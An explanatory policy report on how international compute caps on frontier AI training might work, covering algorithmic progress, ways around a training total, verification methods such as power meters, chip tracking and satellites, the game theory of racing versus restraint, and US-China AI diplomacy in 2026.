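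A cap would still slow AI progress, because developers could improve their methods but no longer increase compute. Epoch AI has estimated that frontier training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in methods, that multiplies effective compute by about 13 each year. If governments froze training runs at today's largest size and methods kept improving threefold a year, developers would need about 12 years to make the progress they would have made in five without the cap. If methods improved sixfold a year, they would need about nine.

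The slowdown is smaller if compute now contributes less to progress. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* roughly estimates that algorithmic progress accounts for 60% to 80% of all AI progress. On that estimate, five years of progress would take six to eight years under the freeze. All these figures assume that the freeze does not slow the search for better methods.

### Anthropic's training runs

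On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion of the news, that many of the models used considerably less and that the figure includes post-training.

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. As 机器之心 reports, he thinks a developer with no limit on its internal research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. His point is about the size of a single run, which is what most proposed caps limit.

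This is a problem for the plans with a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models could have used ten times as much compute without exceeding it. If Kaplan is right, a company could keep building more capable models for years without reaching the ceiling, and regulators would have to rely almost entirely on the license requirements that start at 10²⁵ FLOP. Even those requirements would not cover models trained with less compute than that.

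A further problem with Aguirre's plan is that its exemption from strict liability could cover frontier models. Developers would qualify if they used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP and kept to a speed limit. Whether a frontier model qualified would depend on his rules for counting compute cumulatively, and Anthropic has not published a total calculated that way.

Current laws have a similar gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to identify frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP.

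But the models that "most" leaves out may be the ones that matter. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶. He suggests Fable 5.0 might have used 3 × 10²⁶, and guesses that the pre-training run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* mentions an earlier guess of about 10²⁷ for Mythos Preview. If these figures are roughly right, a 10²⁷ ceiling would stop Anthropic's next big run, but would come too late to stop any model the company has already released.

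The disclosure suggests that the MIRI cap leaves a smaller margin than its drafters had reason to expect. The cap is still a hundredth of 10²⁶, however, so the disclosure does not show that anyone could build a frontier model within it today. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that new development methods could weaken it.

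### Would methods keep improving under a cap?

Researchers need compute to find better methods as well as to use them. If finding them takes a lot of compute, a cap would slow algorithmic progress too, and the table above would be too pessimistic.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025), Peter Barnett, who helped draft MIRI's agreement, listed 36 innovations used in the pre-training of two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP its inventors used to develop it and the speed of their hardware. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, which is stricter than the 16 that MIRI's agreement would allow outside monitored sites.

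Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He may overstate how much progress would survive a cap. The compute needed for innovations that used significant resources roughly doubled each year, so future ones may be harder to find on a few chips. Developers also had to try ideas in large models before they knew which were worth adopting. On the other hand, the inventors were not trying to save compute, and might have managed with less if a cap had given them a strong reason to try.

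Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), found a different reason to think a cap might slow progress. They started from an estimate, based on the 2024 study, that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By training small models with and without the best-known innovations, they could explain a gain of less than 10 times. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

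The researchers found much of the missing gain when they varied the size of the training runs. The Transformer is the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with compute. When they extrapolated this to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to Transformers. Small models had improved far more slowly than the headline figure suggests.

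This is encouraging for supporters of a low cap, since a threefold or sixfold yearly gain measured at the frontier may overstate what developers can do with little compute. But it may not help them much at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still a large training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of an innovation that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. If the gain rises smoothly in between, it is about 1.8 at 10²², where MIRI's monitoring begins, and about 3 at 10²⁴. Researchers limited to small runs would get less from such an innovation and might not notice how valuable it was.

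A cap on the size of each run also does not limit the number of runs. On the assumptions used earlier, a company with 100,000 H100s could complete about 3,000 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, enough for a very large research program. A treaty would have to limit these runs separately, as the MIRI draft does by requiring approval for each one.

How much this would achieve depends on whether researchers are short of compute or short of ideas and labor. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

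labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Halving both research compute and labor halves a company's speed. If the company cuts its research compute to a quarter and keeps its labor the same, it works at 54% of its former speed. If AI agents also give it ten times as much labor, it works almost twice as fast as it did before the cut.

Tadepalli applied the model to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to give them more compute, and Tadepalli calculates that after allowing for this, AI's own share is less than half. He argues from this for regulating research compute. His result supports limits like the 15% share better than a cap on individual runs, but the model's exponents are one forecaster's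 estimates, and nobody has tested them on a company under such a limit.

### Ways around a training total

Some ways of making AI more capable add little to a model's training total, and others add compute that a treaty may not count.

Reinforcement learning has been the most important of these so far. Epoch AI found that after OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best scores on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. A cap can cover reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, but the drafters have to decide which computation counts as training. The model writes many attempts at each task, and the software may discard most of them without changing the model's weights. A company would have a reason to classify the computation used to write those attempts as inference, so that it didn't count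 toward the cap.

A trained model can often do better without further training if it works on a task for longer. In early reasoning models, this helped only up to about the amount of compute they had used on each task in training. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some newer models keep improving well past that point, and calls this "compute extrapolation". The developers of these models may never have seen what they can do with a large inference compute budget.

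Such a budget can be small beside the cost of training. If 10,000 copies of a model with 100 billion weights each write 10 million tokens, at two FLOP per weight for each token, they use about

10,000 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²² FLOP

Training the model on 10 trillion tokens would have taken 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 300 times as much. Only a limit on running models, such as Aguirre's, could restrict the 10,000 copies.

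Distillation can also take very little compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them. One of these, based on a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Even if each example was 10,000 tokens long and the model trained on all of them twice, the training took only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than the MIRI draft would monitor. Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist, and someone has to build the larger model first. But if a treaty leaves powerful models in use, people can still train other models on their outputs, and it is hard to tell a customer who asks many questions from one who is collecting training data.

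Distributed training gets around limits on the size of a cluster, though it does not reduce the total compute used. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023) reports that small language models trained across eight groups of chips performed as well as conventionally trained ones, even though the groups communicated 500 times less than usual. A hundred hidden sites with 16 H100s each could in principle reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, or two weeks if the slow connections halved their efficiency. The MIRI draft would treat these sites as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover that they were working together.

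### Lowering the cap

To keep the permitted capability constant for five years, governments would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²¹ if training methods became three times as efficient each year, and to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ if they became six times as efficient each year. One H100 GPU can do the first amount of computation in about seven weeks and the second in about a day and a half.

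Long before then, inspectors would be looking for equipment that fits in an ordinary room. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how a falling threshold would affect three parts of a treaty. Monitoring declared chips would become more expensive but would still work. Tracking new chips from the factory would also still work in principle. Finding hidden chips would become intractable first.

A higher cap leaves more room for reductions. After five years of cuts to match algorithmic progress, a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would have fallen to about 4 × 10²⁴ if progress were threefold a year, or 1.3 × 10²³ if it were sixfold. Runs at those limits are still big enough to need many chips or a long time. But the ceiling would hold capability at a level that is a thousand times higher in compute terms. Progress at these rates cannot continue forever, since a model has to do some minimum amount of computation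 to learn from its data, but nobody knows how far away that minimum is.

### Restricting research as well

The MIRI draft bans some AI research because governments could not keep lowering its cap for long. Even an imperfect ban could give them several more years before they had to reduce the cap. If it halved the rate of progress, so that two years of work took four, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after five years would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2.4 × 10²⁶. At the faster rate, the figure would be 8.8 × 10²⁵ instead of 7.8 × 10²⁷.

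Barnett's results show that researchers can find many innovations with very few chips. This makes such a ban necessary but also hard to enforce, because inspectors cannot rely on tracking chips to catch the research. The draft would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and the scarcity of people with the right skills. That last safeguard is weaker now that AI agents can do much of the work. Existing models would stay in use under the draft, and a small group with access to them might be able to do the work of a much larger one.

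Publishing less might be the easiest part to enforce. Plan A would instead publish everything and rely on inspectors to watch every cluster large enough to exploit what is published. The commenter backslashN says Anthropic's disclosure makes this approach look less safe. Another commenter in the same discussion concludes that Plan A's slowdown could not last as long as hoped.

### Measuring capability directly

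Regulators could also limit what models can do instead of their training compute. A capability limit would not weaken as methods improved, and it would automatically cover gains from reinforcement learning and distillation. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks an overall capability index would be harder to game than loss. A company can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, but it can lower its score on an index of useful abilities only by selling a worse product or lying, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

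Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Measures of progress also diverge. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's finding that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in capability scores. Researchers do not agree on why. A regulator who relied on loss would have been far more alarmed than one who relied on capability scores.

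Tillman's compute extrapolation adds another difficulty, because if a model keeps improving with a larger budget, its score depends on how much the testers spend. A criminal group might not be able to outspend the testers, but a government or the model's developer easily could.

Testers also need access to unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the company's best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, and an internal model from November scores 186.3. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the internal model, even though it was already helping with research. Outside evaluators can test such models if the company allows it, but they may not be able to publish the reasons for their conclusions. METR was free to give its overall view of the risk at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to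 keep it from other developers. Foreign governments are unlikely to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

Compute is most useful here for deciding when to test. A regulator could require a test of the partly trained model each time its compute doubled, which would mean six or seven tests between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and could stop the run after a bad result. A model that has not yet had reinforcement learning may show little of what it will later be able to do, so testers would have to give a copy of the model some extra training before each test. None of this would work on projects the regulator did not know about, so governments would still have to find the chips those projects used.

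## Could violations be detected?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of inspectors enforcing a compute cap into three tasks: monitoring declared data centers for forbidden training runs, tracking new AI chips from the factory to a declared site, and searching for existing chips that their owners have not declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, which would leave inspectors seeing only the chips that owners chose to show them.

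Most proposals concentrate on declared sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, neither Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan nor Aguirre's includes a method for finding hidden sites.

Many of the methods for all three tasks are still unfinished. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that governments could begin physical inspections at once, but that the vast majority of other methods needed years of research first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance, three technical and three that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. The table combines Ansari's ratings with Baker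 and colleagues' assessments.

| Task | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Watching declared sites | Inspectors and cameras | Usable now |
| | Power meters | Usable now for rough detection; picking out AI training needs more engineering |
| | Devices that monitor network traffic | Need design and testing |
| | Rerunning declared work | Needs research, and computers that both sides trust |
| | Meters built into chips | Need research, then years to spread |
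| Tracking new chips | Analysis of trade data | Usable now |
| | Chip registry, location checks by software | Need engineering but no new science |
| Finding hidden chips | Satellites | Usable now for large sites |
| | Whistleblower programs, interviews | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |

### Watching declared data centers

The simplest method is to send inspectors, who can count the chips in a building, install cameras and check that no chips leave. This takes a lot of labor, and an inspector who visits twice a year does not know what happens between visits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission solved the second problem by stationing full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant, starting in 1978. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests doing the same at AI companies.

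AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes this idea furthest, proposing that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could question staff and read internal messages, code and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records. Inspectors could look up the jobs that used the most compute and find out what each was for, which a meter can't show. This would require no new technology, but it would give each country a close look at the other's trade secrets. Much of the technical research on verification is meant to provide similar assurance with less access.

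Power meters could help detect training. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's electricity use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips answering users' questions don't produce this rhythm. In April, Ansari noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported results for operators who made no attempt to hide training. Its method recognized at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases where there was no such run.

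At that rate, an honest data center would set off about three false alarms a day, so the researchers also tested a whole day of readings together. This daily test caught at least 87% of runs under the best concealment they tried, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If inspectors applied it to 1,000 honest data centers, they would get about one false alarm a day, which they could probably handle with visits. In small experiments, concealment also raised the compute needed for training to between roughly two and nearly four times the usual amount.

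These results come from simulated power data, and nobody has yet repeated them at a real data center. The meter also detects a rhythm in power use rather than training directly, so other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger it.

A cap limits how much computation takes place, which is harder to measure. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on Nvidia A100 chips and found that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work greater than the chips' entire declared capacity. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under strict conditions, the upper bound on hidden work fell to 5.9% of capacity. A real cheat could probably hide less. But in a data center with 100,000 H100s, 5.9% of capacity is enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days, though reaching 10²⁷ would take more than five years.

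To make reruns possible, a developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training and records which data it used. Inspectors start from one saved copy, repeat a stretch of the training, and check that they arrive at the next copy. They then add up the chip-hours of all the jobs they have confirmed and work out whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. The reruns have to take place on computers that both countries trust not to leak the model or falsify the result, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to achieve.

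Inspectors could also monitor the data going in and out of a building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record the time and a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that passed through it. The operator would later have to show that the declared jobs accounted for all the traffic. So far the gateway is only a schematic design.

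Inspectors could instead slow the traffic between groups of chips, as the MIRI draft suggests. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the outside, which they think engineers could build with minor changes to existing technology. Ansari doubts that this approach would work for long, given the progress in distributed training.

Meters inside the chips would be the most direct solution. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are meant for debugging and would not withstand tampering by the chip's owner. Nvidia's chips also have security features that can prove what software a chip is running, but when Ansari wrote, these features did not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which include every frontier training run. Ansari argues that it would be enough for tampering to leave traces that an inspector could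 find, even if the chips were not tamper-proof, because a well-equipped state laboratory could alter a few chips one by one but would struggle to alter thousands. A secret flaw added at the factory would be more serious, since every chip from the production line could have it.

If all these methods leave doubt, inspectors can still turn to the MIRI draft's last resort and switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider declared sites a solvable problem, although nobody can use the chips for legal work while they are off. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) also think governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install the equipment. That effort has hardly begun, and in November 2026 Shih, Song and colleagues, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, still saw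 a need for more research and testing to find arrangements that both countries would accept.

### Tracking new chips

Because so few companies make advanced chips and their parts, inspectors could record each chip when it left the factory and track it through packaging and testing to its installation at a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today. If it didn't, governments could stop production at the few factories involved.

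Inspectors would also want to know that a chip stayed where its owner installed it. A server at a known location could check this by sending the chip a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometers away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The system would be only as reliable as the secret key that each chip uses to identify itself, and Scher and Thiergart think current chips do not protect their keys well enough against a hostile government.

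The US Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. It would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or timed signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

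Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers. Inspectors who looked only for huge buildings might miss a training run distributed across several sites, but every site needs chips from the same few suppliers. If tracking worked perfectly from the day a treaty began, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once.

### Finding hidden chips

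That one search would be large. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips. Governments could do much better than a small research group, particularly if they could demand sales records. These records should show fairly well how many chips exist, but they give only the buyer's address, and a chip may have changed hands since. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could trace many of the chips missing from the catalog, but that about a million would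 still be unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. AI Frontiers is more confident that sales records, satellite images and electricity data would reveal any large project.

Satellites find data centers mainly by their cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Known data centers at least this large |
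|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a site the size of a shipping container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes from one researcher, Joshua Clymer, who tested a classifier for recognizing data centers. The classifier found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every site below it. But the sample included only four of these smaller sites, and the largest used 3.2 megawatts, so we don't know how well the classifier would detect sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Better software might also find some of the sites it missed.

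Other ways of searching have similar limits. Electricity records can reveal a large load that runs day and night, but smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way. A cheating government could also withhold the records. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over the country. Vibration and noise sensors can help confirm a suspected site, even an underground one, but they have to be nearby, so inspectors must already know where to look.

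All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide computing sites. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They say this is the least certain part of their study. It relies on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect much more. The study does not cover ordinary computer processors, gaming chips, legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

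People may be better than satellites at revealing a secret project. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as ready to use. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Extending the MIRI draft's offer of asylum to informants' families might encourage more people to come forward. The draft also provides for interviews with researchers, much as chemical weapons inspectors may interview a plant's staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

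Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. If, for illustration, each person independently had a 1% chance of informing in any year, a project with 500 people would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret for a year (0.99⁵⁰⁰), while one with 50 people would have about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰). A government could also staff the project with people it considered loyal. AI agents make whistleblowing less likely by letting a project run with fewer people, and Scher expects the agents themselves to be considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

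### Low ceilings are harder to verify

The size of site that inspectors can find determines which caps they can verify. Suppose an H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a training run achieves 40% of that speed. A site with 10,000 of them, at the limit of what satellites reliably find, then performs

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

A site performing 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days, and would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight years. The table gives the times for other sites and caps.

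| H100s at the hidden site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

These figures are conservative. Under the assumptions MIRI used for its draft (8-bit numbers and 50% utilization), each time would be about 40% as long.

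A high ceiling is therefore much easier to police, as long as inspectors can find every site with 10,000 chips or more. Even if they missed dozens of smaller sites, none could exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP by itself for several years. By then, someone might have revealed such a site, or inspectors might have found it another way. If governments can hide a site with 100,000 chips, even this ceiling is insecure, because that site could exceed it in less than ten months.

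To ensure that any secret run would take at least a year, inspectors would have to find every site with more than about 80,000 chips for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 80 chips for a cap of 10²⁴. No method in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey can reliably find an 80-chip site from outside. MIRI's limit is lower still, at 16 chips and perhaps later eight, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of about eight. Baker and colleagues' six methods do not solve the problem of small sites, because they are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and 1,000 chips could break MIRI's cap on training compute in one month.

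A low ceiling makes cheating more rewarding and harder to detect, but it also keeps legal AI weaker, so a high ceiling would not necessarily be safer. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, whatever the ceiling. A licensed company could openly do a training run of that size if the ceiling were 10²⁷ FLOP, but with a ceiling of 10²⁴ the hidden run would be more than a hundred times larger than any legal one.

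A low limit helps inspectors in one respect. MIRI's draft also limits undeclared chips, so inspectors who found 1,000 of them in a warehouse would not have to prove what the owner had used them for. Plans with higher ceilings can include a similar rule, as *A Narrow Path* does by licensing clusters of about 100 H100s. If inspectors missed a site of that size, its owner would have broken the licensing rule but would need centuries to exceed the cap with those chips.

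Better chips will gradually make any compute ceiling harder to verify, even if the compute needed for a dangerous model stops falling. If a new generation of chips does three times as much computing with the same electricity, a 10-megawatt site will hold the equivalent of 30,000 H100s and could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than three years.

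## Would governments agree, and how would they enforce a limit?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither had offered to limit how much compute its companies use. Whether they ever will depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is, and on what it expects the other to do.

### When racing pays and when restraint does

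Suppose two rival countries each choose either to race to superintelligence or to hold back. On an invented scale, a country scores 100 if it alone builds a superintelligence and controls it, and 20 if its rival does. Both score 60 if neither builds one, and 0 if anyone loses control, because everyone dies. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

If the chance of losing control is 10%, a country that races alone can expect a score of 90 (90% of 100), and its rival can expect 18 (90% of 20). The table gives the American score first.

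| 10% chance of losing control | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| **US races** | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

Racing is better for the United States whatever China does. It scores 90 instead of 60 if China holds back, and 54 instead of 18 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and score 54, although both would have scored 60 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it on its own, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

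Now raise the chance of losing control to 50%.

| 50% chance of losing control | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **US races** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China does too, but it still does better by racing if China races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Two countries in this position could settle into either restraint or a race. Restraint requires a lot of trust, because with these scores a country does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

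The change from one game to the other comes when racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint:

100 × (1 − risk) < 60, or risk > 40%

A 10% chance of extinction, the figure on which Scher and colleagues base their case, is enough here to make both countries prefer a treaty to a race, but not to make them keep the treaty without enforcement.

The choice also depends on how much a government thinks it would gain by winning. It might doubt that superintelligence would let it dominate a rival with nuclear weapons, or might expect spies to steal the model within months. If it scored winning at 70 instead of 100, it would prefer mutual restraint at any risk above about 14%. A government that feared economic stagnation, and so gave a world without superintelligence a low score, would prefer restraint only at a much higher risk. Both governments also have to hold beliefs that favor restraint.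 If the United States puts the risk at 50% and China puts it at 10%, China will race, and the best American response is to race too.

Enforcement can do some of the work that fear does not. Suppose a country that breaks the treaty loses its project when it is caught and ends up with a score of 30. At a 10% risk, cheating then pays only if

90 × (1 − chance of being caught) + 30 × (chance of being caught) > 60,

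which means a chance of being caught below 50%. Governments that think superintelligence is probably safe might therefore still comply, as long as they expected inspectors to find most violations and other countries to respond harshly.

### The September calls and the Washington summit

President Trump and President Xi agreed to begin new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think such talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. A government can want talks for that reason even if it doesn't believe that AI might kill everyone.

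The AI companies asked for much more. On September 12 Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development, including a "speed limit" agreed with China, and Altman asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown. Altman also suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

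The American and Chinese governments both rejected the idea on September 14. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would get in the way of sound global governance. Trump's slogan fits the prisoner's dilemma well, since in it he puts a very high value on winning and gives no weight to the risk.

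Many people in China also suspected the companies' motives. Forlini quotes Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, who called Amodei's letter "self-serving editorializing" that came just as Chinese models were catching up. Amodei also wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, so Chinese officials could see his proposal as a request that China slow down while remaining short of chips.

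The suspicion is a serious obstacle to a deal, even though it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is. Under a slowdown that preserves the current order, the country in second place would have to stay there. A fixed cap might be easier for China to accept in this respect, because the largest legal training run would be the same size in China and the United States. American companies would still have more chips, so they could do more runs.

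Before the summit, American and Chinese officials discussed AI at their trade talks, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. The American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. When the presidents met at the White House on September 24, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

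At their summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

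Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He probably had in mind an international body that could approve or forbid training runs in the United States. Most of the treaty drafts would create such a body.

The name of the dialogue could also confuse later negotiations. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the White House says China agreed to the term. Campaigners use "superintelligence" for something that does not exist yet. A treaty banning it would need to define the word carefully, or one side could read it as a ban on chatbots.

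### Did the November exchange take place?

Chinese negotiators had little time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November, according to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which reprinted a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary suggested that China and the United States agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also suggested that they decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a country that failed to report one, and that they bring more countries into the discussion. It did not suggest a limit on compute, though these are sensible things to settle before negotiating any limit.

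The date of the first meeting remained vague. On October 8 a reporter asked when it would be and whether senior officials would attend, and China's foreign ministry referred the question to other departments, Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reported. In a November 10 speech, Bessent connected the dialogue with the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarized the plan as sharing testing methods and creating a direct channel for alerts.

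Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence". The account does not mention a session of the dialogue. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

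The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military action on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had also agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). On November 28, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work.

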